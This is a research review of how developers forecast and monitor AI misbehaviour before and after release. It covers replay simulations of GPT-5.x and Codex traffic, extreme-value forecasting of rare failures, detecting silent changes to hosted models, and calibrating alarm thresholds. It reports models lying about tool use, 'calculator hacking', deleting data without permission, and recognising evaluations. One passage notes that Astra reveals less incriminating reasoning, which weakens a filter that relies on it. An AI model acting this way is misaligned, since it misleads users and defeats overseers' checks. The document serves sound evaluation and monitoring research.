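The test gave no support to the claim that the simulation forecasts better overall than assuming no change. For each category, the team scored both forecasts by how probable each made the number of cases later observed, and took the difference between the two scores. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so the team flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination. In 66% of these combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had with the real signs (p = 0.66).

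This score gives most weight to common behaviours, and a few categories decided the result. The table lists the eight categories in which the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In these categories, a developer using the forecasts would have expected a change from GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
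|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

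The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. In the last three rows, the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose, so each error would have falsely reassured the developer. The worst forecast, about a twentieth of the actual rate, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. For their directional results, Williams and colleagues compared one simulation with another rather than with measured rates. This cancels some errors that the simulations share and is probably the better way to use the method.

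The paper also reports that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The first figure overstates the simulation's advantage, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in any category selected for changing that much. Developers also can't know before release which categories those will be. Still, an accurate forecast of no change is of little use to a developer, so the method's value should be judged on the large changes.

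OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, it found and corrected two errors, and both corrections helped the rival methods. The comparison with Challenging Prompts gave p = 0.13 for the forecasts made before release, 0.006 for the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. The team does not treat the last figure as confirmation. The comparison with no change was not close to significant in any version.

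The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once, in a retrospective test. The team audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team had calculated that a behaviour occurring 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The clean result therefore rules out new behaviours above that rate only if the audit always notices something that occurs ten times. Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour with only ten cases.

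### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then used it to replay its own conversations. Both the model and the conversations matched real use, so any gap between the misbehaviour rate in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate had to come from the environment. The gap between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, had to come from the change in conversations.

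The forecast's total error is the product of the error from the environment and the error from using older conversations. If the environment makes a rate three times too low and the older conversations make it twice too high, the forecast is two thirds of the true rate. A small total error can therefore result from two larger errors that partly cancel. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations never accounted for more than about a 2.5-fold error in any category. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight.

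The main suspected problem was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated a month later returns different pages. Calculator hacking consists of misusing a browser, so it is unsurprising that an unfaithful environment affected it most.

Williams and colleagues take the result as good news, because engineers can fix a test environment but cannot know in advance what users will ask. The result may not hold for bigger changes. Successive GPT-5 models did broadly the same things for the same people, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities. A new tool can attract requests that appear in no earlier conversation.

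Fixing the environment has also been slow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety report published with that model, included forecasts of this kind with a warning that some had significant biases. Three months later, in its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations still missed the real rates by a median of 1.5-fold. Random variation could explain only some of the errors. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much in the meantime to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened. A forecast that nobody can check loses much of its advantage over an ordinary test, so the team needs to keep a working copy of the old simulation as well as the old judge.

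The actual rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, rates varied more between weeks of the same release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Users' changing habits could have caused the weekly variation, but so could OpenAI's edits to its system prompts during these periods. They had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones would have been more useful.

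A forecast used as the baseline for a betting test has the same weakness as a rate estimated from too few runs. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 15, an ordinary error for this method, a gambler betting on 15 would raise a false alarm after roughly 280,000 replies, a small amount of traffic for ChatGPT. A monitoring team would do better to use the forecast only until it has measured the real rate.

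### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI notes elsewhere that such evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Adding more test prompts cannot remove this mismatch between behaviour in tests and in use, because a model that recognises one artificial prompt will probably recognise the others too.

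Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A separate monitor searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two sets of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour.

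For chat, replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. The forecasts can still be wrong, as calculator hacking shows, because a difference in the environment can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't notice it.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because they act on systems outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and nobody can fully restore the state of every system it touched. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

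OpenAI solved this by having another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, GPT-5.4 supplied the result. To make the results realistic, this simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real output.

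To test how realistic the simulations were, the team showed another model a real ending and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the model chose the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time. With all the additional information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real runs.

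The 49.5% is a good result, but a stronger guesser might still find differences. The team had improved the instructions for the simulator and the guesser in alternation over eight rounds. OpenAI reported 42% when GPT-5.6 Sol was both the guesser and the model redoing the runs. The endings can also differ because different models wrote them, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that the tools were unrealistic. A more basic limitation is that the record of the original run helps most when the new model issues similar commands, and a model that misbehaves in a new way will tend to issue different ones.

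The best evidence that the method works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulation, it deleted data without permission and took other seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI then monitored its employees' use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude", though it did not publish the figures.

The next forecast was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed Codex tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, too large a difference to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra may show this awareness more often in general, or it may have been responding to something artificial in the simulation. The original traffic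 can't distinguish between these explanations because it came from a mix of other models.

When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Reasoning about grading or monitoring in general was about as common in simulated traffic as in real traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the guessing test, where the simulated run passed as the real one 42.6% of the time. But that test measures whether another model can tell two runs apart when it sees them side by side, not whether Astra suspected anything. Dropping the suspicious runs works only if a suspicious model writes its suspicion down, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. Repeating the awareness measurement on Astra's real traffic would be more convincing.

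### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts differed from the real rates of later models by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

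The forecasts are surprisingly good given that the conversations are old and many are trivial. Two thirds of the WildChat sample in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying the conversations still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the judge increased the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

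In the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to get a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves, but would learn little about an agent from it. Only OpenAI could check the forecasts against real traffic, so nobody knows whether WildChat, which consists of conversations with ChatGPT, works as well for other companies' models.

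### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion. A replay that finds no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, by the calculation described earlier, but doesn't show how far below that bound the rate is. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. This can reveal more about rare failures from the same number of replays, as long as the team knows which conversations are likely to cause trouble.

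Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each prompt than whether a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Sampling many replies to the same prompt gives an estimate of the probability that it produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would look safe in most tests, but it is much more worrying than one the model always refuses.

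A larger deployment will include worse prompts than any in the test, and the question is how much worse. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, offers an answer. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms that the largest values in a sample can take. If ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

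log(1/n) = aψ_n + b,

where a and b are constants. Plotted against log n, the highest scores lie on a straight line. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the size of the deployment.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It should then be 2.25 at one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 at one in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore elicit the misbehaviour about one time in 50, compared with about one time in 1,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

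The same curve gives the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when each prompt receives one reply. If the elicitation probabilities are p_1 to p_n, that chance is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For 100,000 prompts, each with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, having a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one. They used as few as 100 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been enormous. A simpler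 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release a model that it should hold back.

The method also did better than the bell curve at forecasting how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under 100,000 system prompts, though these were multiple-choice questions. The experiment on harmful requests used whole replies instead of a single sentence, so it had to be smaller. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

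The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the future ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool, and they say they did not study what happens when the prompts change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probabilities for each prompt with less compute and then makes similar forecasts. Its test has the same limitation because it randomly splits 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests into a test set and a simulated deployment, so most requests appear in both. In real use, prompts change because attackers try something else when an attack fails and ordinary users find new uses for a better model.

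The line can also mislead when the distribution has not changed at all. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare kind of prompt that makes up a share ε of the traffic and behaves differently from the rest. The probability that a test of m prompts contains none of them while a deployment of N contains at least one is approximately

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment of a million will almost certainly include it. When the test misses the rare prompts, its ten highest scores contain no information about them, and a line that fits those scores perfectly can still be far too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring each prompt's probability more accurately, which would make the line more precise but would not solve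 this problem.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the calculation after release, with prompts from live traffic, to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. Fresh prompts would keep the sample up to date. But elicitation probabilities depend on the model as well as the prompt, so the developer would have to measure them all again after every model update.

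## Detecting unannounced changes in hosted models

OpenAI can test a new model on old conversations because it has the model before its customers do. Most companies that build agents rent the model over the internet and may not see a new version until it is already producing outputs for them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that safety findings refer to a model by name, but the provider can change the system behind that name. A customer who tested an agent in March and uses the same model name in June doesn't know whether the results still apply.

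Some OpenAI responses carry a label, system_fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them, so developers can treat a new value as a sign of change. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels from six OpenAI model names, using one prompt and fixed settings. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is supposed to be frozen, returned 129 different labels, and the most common one appeared in only 10% of responses. With so many labels, repeating safety tests at each new one would be impractical. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, so customers have to infer changes from the outputs themselves.

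### Comparing today's outputs with a reference

Let P be the distribution of a model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts when the customer tested the agent, and Q the distribution on the same prompts today. The customer has a sample from each and wants to test the hypothesis that P = Q with a two-sample test. This requires a statistic that measures how different the samples are, and a way to tell how large that statistic gets by chance.

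A permutation test supplies the second part. The customer pools the two samples, then shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, repeating these steps perhaps 1,000 times. If P = Q, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the statistic from the real split should be similar to those from the random splits. The test rejects P = Q if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the random ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

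Early work compared test scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June GPT-4 no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and it called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%, but it would have scored nearly 100% on a test without primes. The size of the measured drift therefore depended heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated releases, so the study measured the effect of a known update rather than detecting a hidden one.

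Comparing samples of a model's outputs can reveal a change without requiring a correct answer to each prompt. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sampled about ten completions for each of 25 prompts and counted the positions at which two completions had the same token. If completions match more often within each of the two samples being compared than between them, the distributions probably differ. In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published, when chance alone would produce one or two such results. Each audit cost less than $1, but running one every hour on many endpoints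 would be expensive.

### Tracking log-probabilities

A sampled token shows only which option the model drew. Some providers also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log-probabilities.

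If the numbers were always the same for an unchanged model, two requests would be enough to detect a change. In practice they fluctuate. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log-probability as a random draw and compare averages. If a_i is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier period, b_i is its average in the later one, and n tokens appear in either, the statistic is

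S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

When a token is missing from a response, the method assigns it the lowest value in that response. A permutation test then shows whether the statistic S is larger than normal variation would produce.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, each made by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Given one comparison between the original and an altered model and another between two samples of the original, the method scored the altered model higher 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it did much worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model less. Even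 the prompt "x" works because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which slightly changes its response to almost any prompt.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, and a comparison needs at least several requests on each side, so detecting a change at that price would take several hours.

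### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The observation time across all endpoints totals 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A false-alarm rate of 5% per comparison would have produced about 19,000 false alarms.

They used a much stricter rule. Each hour they computed S between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those, which compared one day with the previous one. They flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average and also above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Measuring in standard deviations allows for endpoints that are always noisy, and the fixed minimum filters out small shifts.

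The rule is far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It would probably miss a fault that affects only some requests. If 16% of requests reached a wrong server, as at the peak of Claude's routing fault, that server's probabilities would have to differ from the correct ones by a factor of about 500 for S to reach 1.0. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because it compares each day with the day before. Nobody knows its false-alarm or missed-detection rate, because the providers do not publish a full record of their changes.

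The monitoring flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers, or a little under one change per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 years of combined observation, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. The OpenAI result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The OpenAI endpoints included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Ristea and Mavroudis later saw its labels change constantly. The two periods do not overlap, but the contrast suggests that many configuration differences barely affect the outputs.

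Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts these models can quantise them or change the software, although users might expect them to be the most stable because the published weights stay the same. Some of the imbalance is to be expected, because most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about changes they had suspected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes therefore remain plausible but unconfirmed. At least one was probably trivial. An endpoint run by Chutes began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before, which suggests a cosmetic edit to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

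The method also requires providers to return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens, though its own service still accepted them.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A later method manages with sampled tokens alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, and call them border inputs. To see why these help, suppose that only two tokens have a realistic chance and that the model's internal score for the first exceeds its score for the second by d. The probability of the first token is

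p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose the tokens are tied, so d = 0, and an update moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, p jumps from 50% to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. If the first token had instead led by 5 to begin with, it would win practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the prompt would reveal nothing.

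Rounding and small variations in the servers' arithmetic produce many prompts whose answer alternates even at temperature zero, although exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never happen in theory. Chauvin and colleagues find these prompts, called border inputs, by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after trying 2,000. The figure rises to 78% when it includes border inputs found on models that answer only after paid reasoning.

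They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check sends each of the five prompts three times. Three answers would be too few with a single prompt, because a model that still alternates evenly between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. After an update that breaks the ties, the model is likely to repeat a single token for each of the five prompts.

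In laboratory tests, hourly checks costing $2.20 a year scored the altered model higher than the unaltered one about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to temperature zero, did so 61% of the time at the same cost and 88% of the time at $67 a year. The new method costs more than log-probability tracking but works on many endpoints that return only text. After a real change, the old prompts are no longer tied, so the customer has to search for new ones, which typically costs less than a cent.

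Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They flagged a change when an endpoint's answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. This happened on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog independently confirms one of the changes. It records that on 29 January the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, so an agent that requested the old model by name would have been running on the new one. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model, and the remaining five have no published explanation.

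### What an alarm means

These alarms show that the model or the way it is served has changed, but not that an agent built on it has become less safe. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 short responses every few hours, compares them with a baseline and accumulates the evidence in e-values, the building blocks of e-processes. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, but there is no sign that anyone's agent behaved worse.

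Some endpoints vary so much that an alarm carries little information. In November 2025, nearly every new batch of Kimi K2 responses from the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while no batch from Moonshot, the model's developer, did. Comparing each batch with one earlier batch works when an endpoint is stable between updates, but if the endpoint keeps switching among several configurations, the customer would need a reference that includes responses from all of them.

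Whether an alarm is false can also depend on what the customer wants to know. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect providers that secretly substitute another model. They tested five open-weight models with each of three added system prompts, leaving the weights unchanged. The test by Gao and colleagues raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, including three in which the system prompt was a single space. Wang and colleagues count all ten as false alarms, which is right if the question is whether the provider swapped the model. But a customer who relies on an earlier safety test should also care about a hidden system prompt, because it may change what the agent does.

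Their own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it calls. The test rejected in only one of the 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Tool choices are also closer to an agent's work than the first token after "x". However, the test is less sensitive to partial substitution, and did not detect GPT-4o-mini answering half of the requests meant for GPT-4o.

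*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for resellers that asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a random number. Each check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test can reject an unchanged model if the settings change, and the answers alone do not show whether a new model, a hidden prompt or something else in the provider's system caused a rejection.

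The absence of an alarm does not prove safety. A provider could shorten answers at busy times, which a check of only the first token could miss, or recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending them to the old model. Frequent cheap checks are most useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests of the behaviour that matters.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what their application requires, test each kind of risk separately and adopt an update only if it passes. With a hosted model, the update may already be live, and the customer can then only change the prompts or switch to another model. The tests must also be large enough to distinguish drift from chance. In a trial with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti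 and colleagues suggest that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but with so few runs, chance explains the result at least as well.

### The smallest behavioural change a test can detect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to work out what a behavioural test can detect. Kaplan defines dispositions as a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown or declining power it does not need. The instrument is a fixed set of questions, with a language model judging the answers. Drift is the change in the percentage of answers that the judge classes as aligned, meaning they show the desired tendency.

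Before looking for drift, Kaplan runs a null test by asking the same model every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected from noise alone.

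The noise determines the minimum detectable drift, which Kaplan defines as the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors because a result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of measurements to exceed it.

With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, both of which gave more varied answers. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

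With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest change a test could detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points. At the upper end of that range, the test would often miss a fall in a model's refusal rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take around 700 questions. Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

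To check that the instrument responds to real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning on stayed within 3 points of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave about 30 points fewer aligned answers on self-interest. A finding of no drift therefore applies only to the settings tested. In a separate experiment with the same share of harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference, so the risk is greatest where an operator switches reasoning off completely.

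Training on good advice also had the side effect of lowering the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen without reasoning, compared with the original models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the set of harmful requests is small, but the drops are large. They are a reason to rerun the safety tests even when a provider describes an update as harmless.

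Kaplan tested two small models that he had altered himself, but no closed models or updates made by a provider. The unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the instrument could detect under the best conditions. Customers of hosted models usually cannot choose the server, so the null test should compare runs from different days to include this variation in the noise.

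The customer also has to do this before the change, because the old model may not be available afterwards. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply. If the judge is also a hosted model and changes, the customer can have the new judge score the old and new replies together.

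## Alarm thresholds calibrated before release

A company that rents a model can test whether the model has changed, but a change may also make the company's own monitor less reliable, because its alarm threshold was set using the old outputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest monitors with a statistical guarantee. After each step, another model reads the output so far and estimates the probability that it is safe. The alarm goes off the first time this score falls below a threshold, λ, which is the same at every step. The meaning of "safe" depends on the task. For mathematics problems, it means that the final answer is correct.

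The false-alarm rate at a given threshold λ depends on the scores that successful runs receive, which a team has to learn from labelled examples. Setting λ to 5% therefore does not ensure a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if the score is a perfectly accurate probability of success. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with such a score, in which 99,000 of 100,000 runs score 0.5% and the other 1,000 score 50%. About 495 runs in the large group succeed, and about 500 in the small one. Stopping every run that scores below 1% would stop about 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

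### From labelled runs to a threshold

Because a single score below λ sets off the alarm, only the lowest score in a run determines whether the monitor flags it, however long the run is. Suppose a team has 99 acceptable trajectories and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. It records the lowest score in each, sorts the 99 numbers and sets λ to the fifth lowest, so the monitor flags four of the 99 runs. Ignoring ties, a new acceptable run sets off the alarm when its lowest score is among the five lowest of all 100. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so the probability of a false alarm is exactly 5%. Raising λ enough to flag a fifth calibration run would increase that probability to 6%, above the team's limit.

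In general, if λ flags k of n acceptable calibration runs and ε is the target, the team picks the largest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Adding 1 to k counts the unseen run as if the monitor had flagged it. With fewer than 19 acceptable runs and a 5% target, even k = 0 fails the condition, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

This rule is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for any loss between 0 and a maximum B. The loss could be 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, or it could be the share of a tumour that an image program fails to mark. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on example i, and suppose that raising λ makes the system more cautious and never increases the loss. (For false alarms the direction is reversed, because lowering λ reduces them.) The rule picks the smallest λ for which

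(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target for the expected loss on a new example.

To see why this works, suppose the team also knew the loss on the new example. It could pick λ′, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. The order of the examples does not affect λ′, so under exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss at λ′ equals their average loss. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with B, the largest possible loss, so it never picks a λ below λ′, and the expected loss is at most α.

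The proof requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. A count of false alarms meets the condition because raising the threshold of Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can only add alarms. A loss that included damage from the guard's own interventions might not meet it, because a more cautious guard could do more harm.

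### One calibration sample or the average over many

The 5% in the example is an average over new runs and over all the calibration samples the team might have drawn. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about conformal risk control in general. But a team usually calibrates once and uses that threshold for months. With 99 calibration runs, the monitor's true false-alarm rate has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 9% chance of exceeding 8%.

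Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread when they calibrated a program that marks polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 images and a target of missing 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target, although some of the variation came from the limited number of test images.

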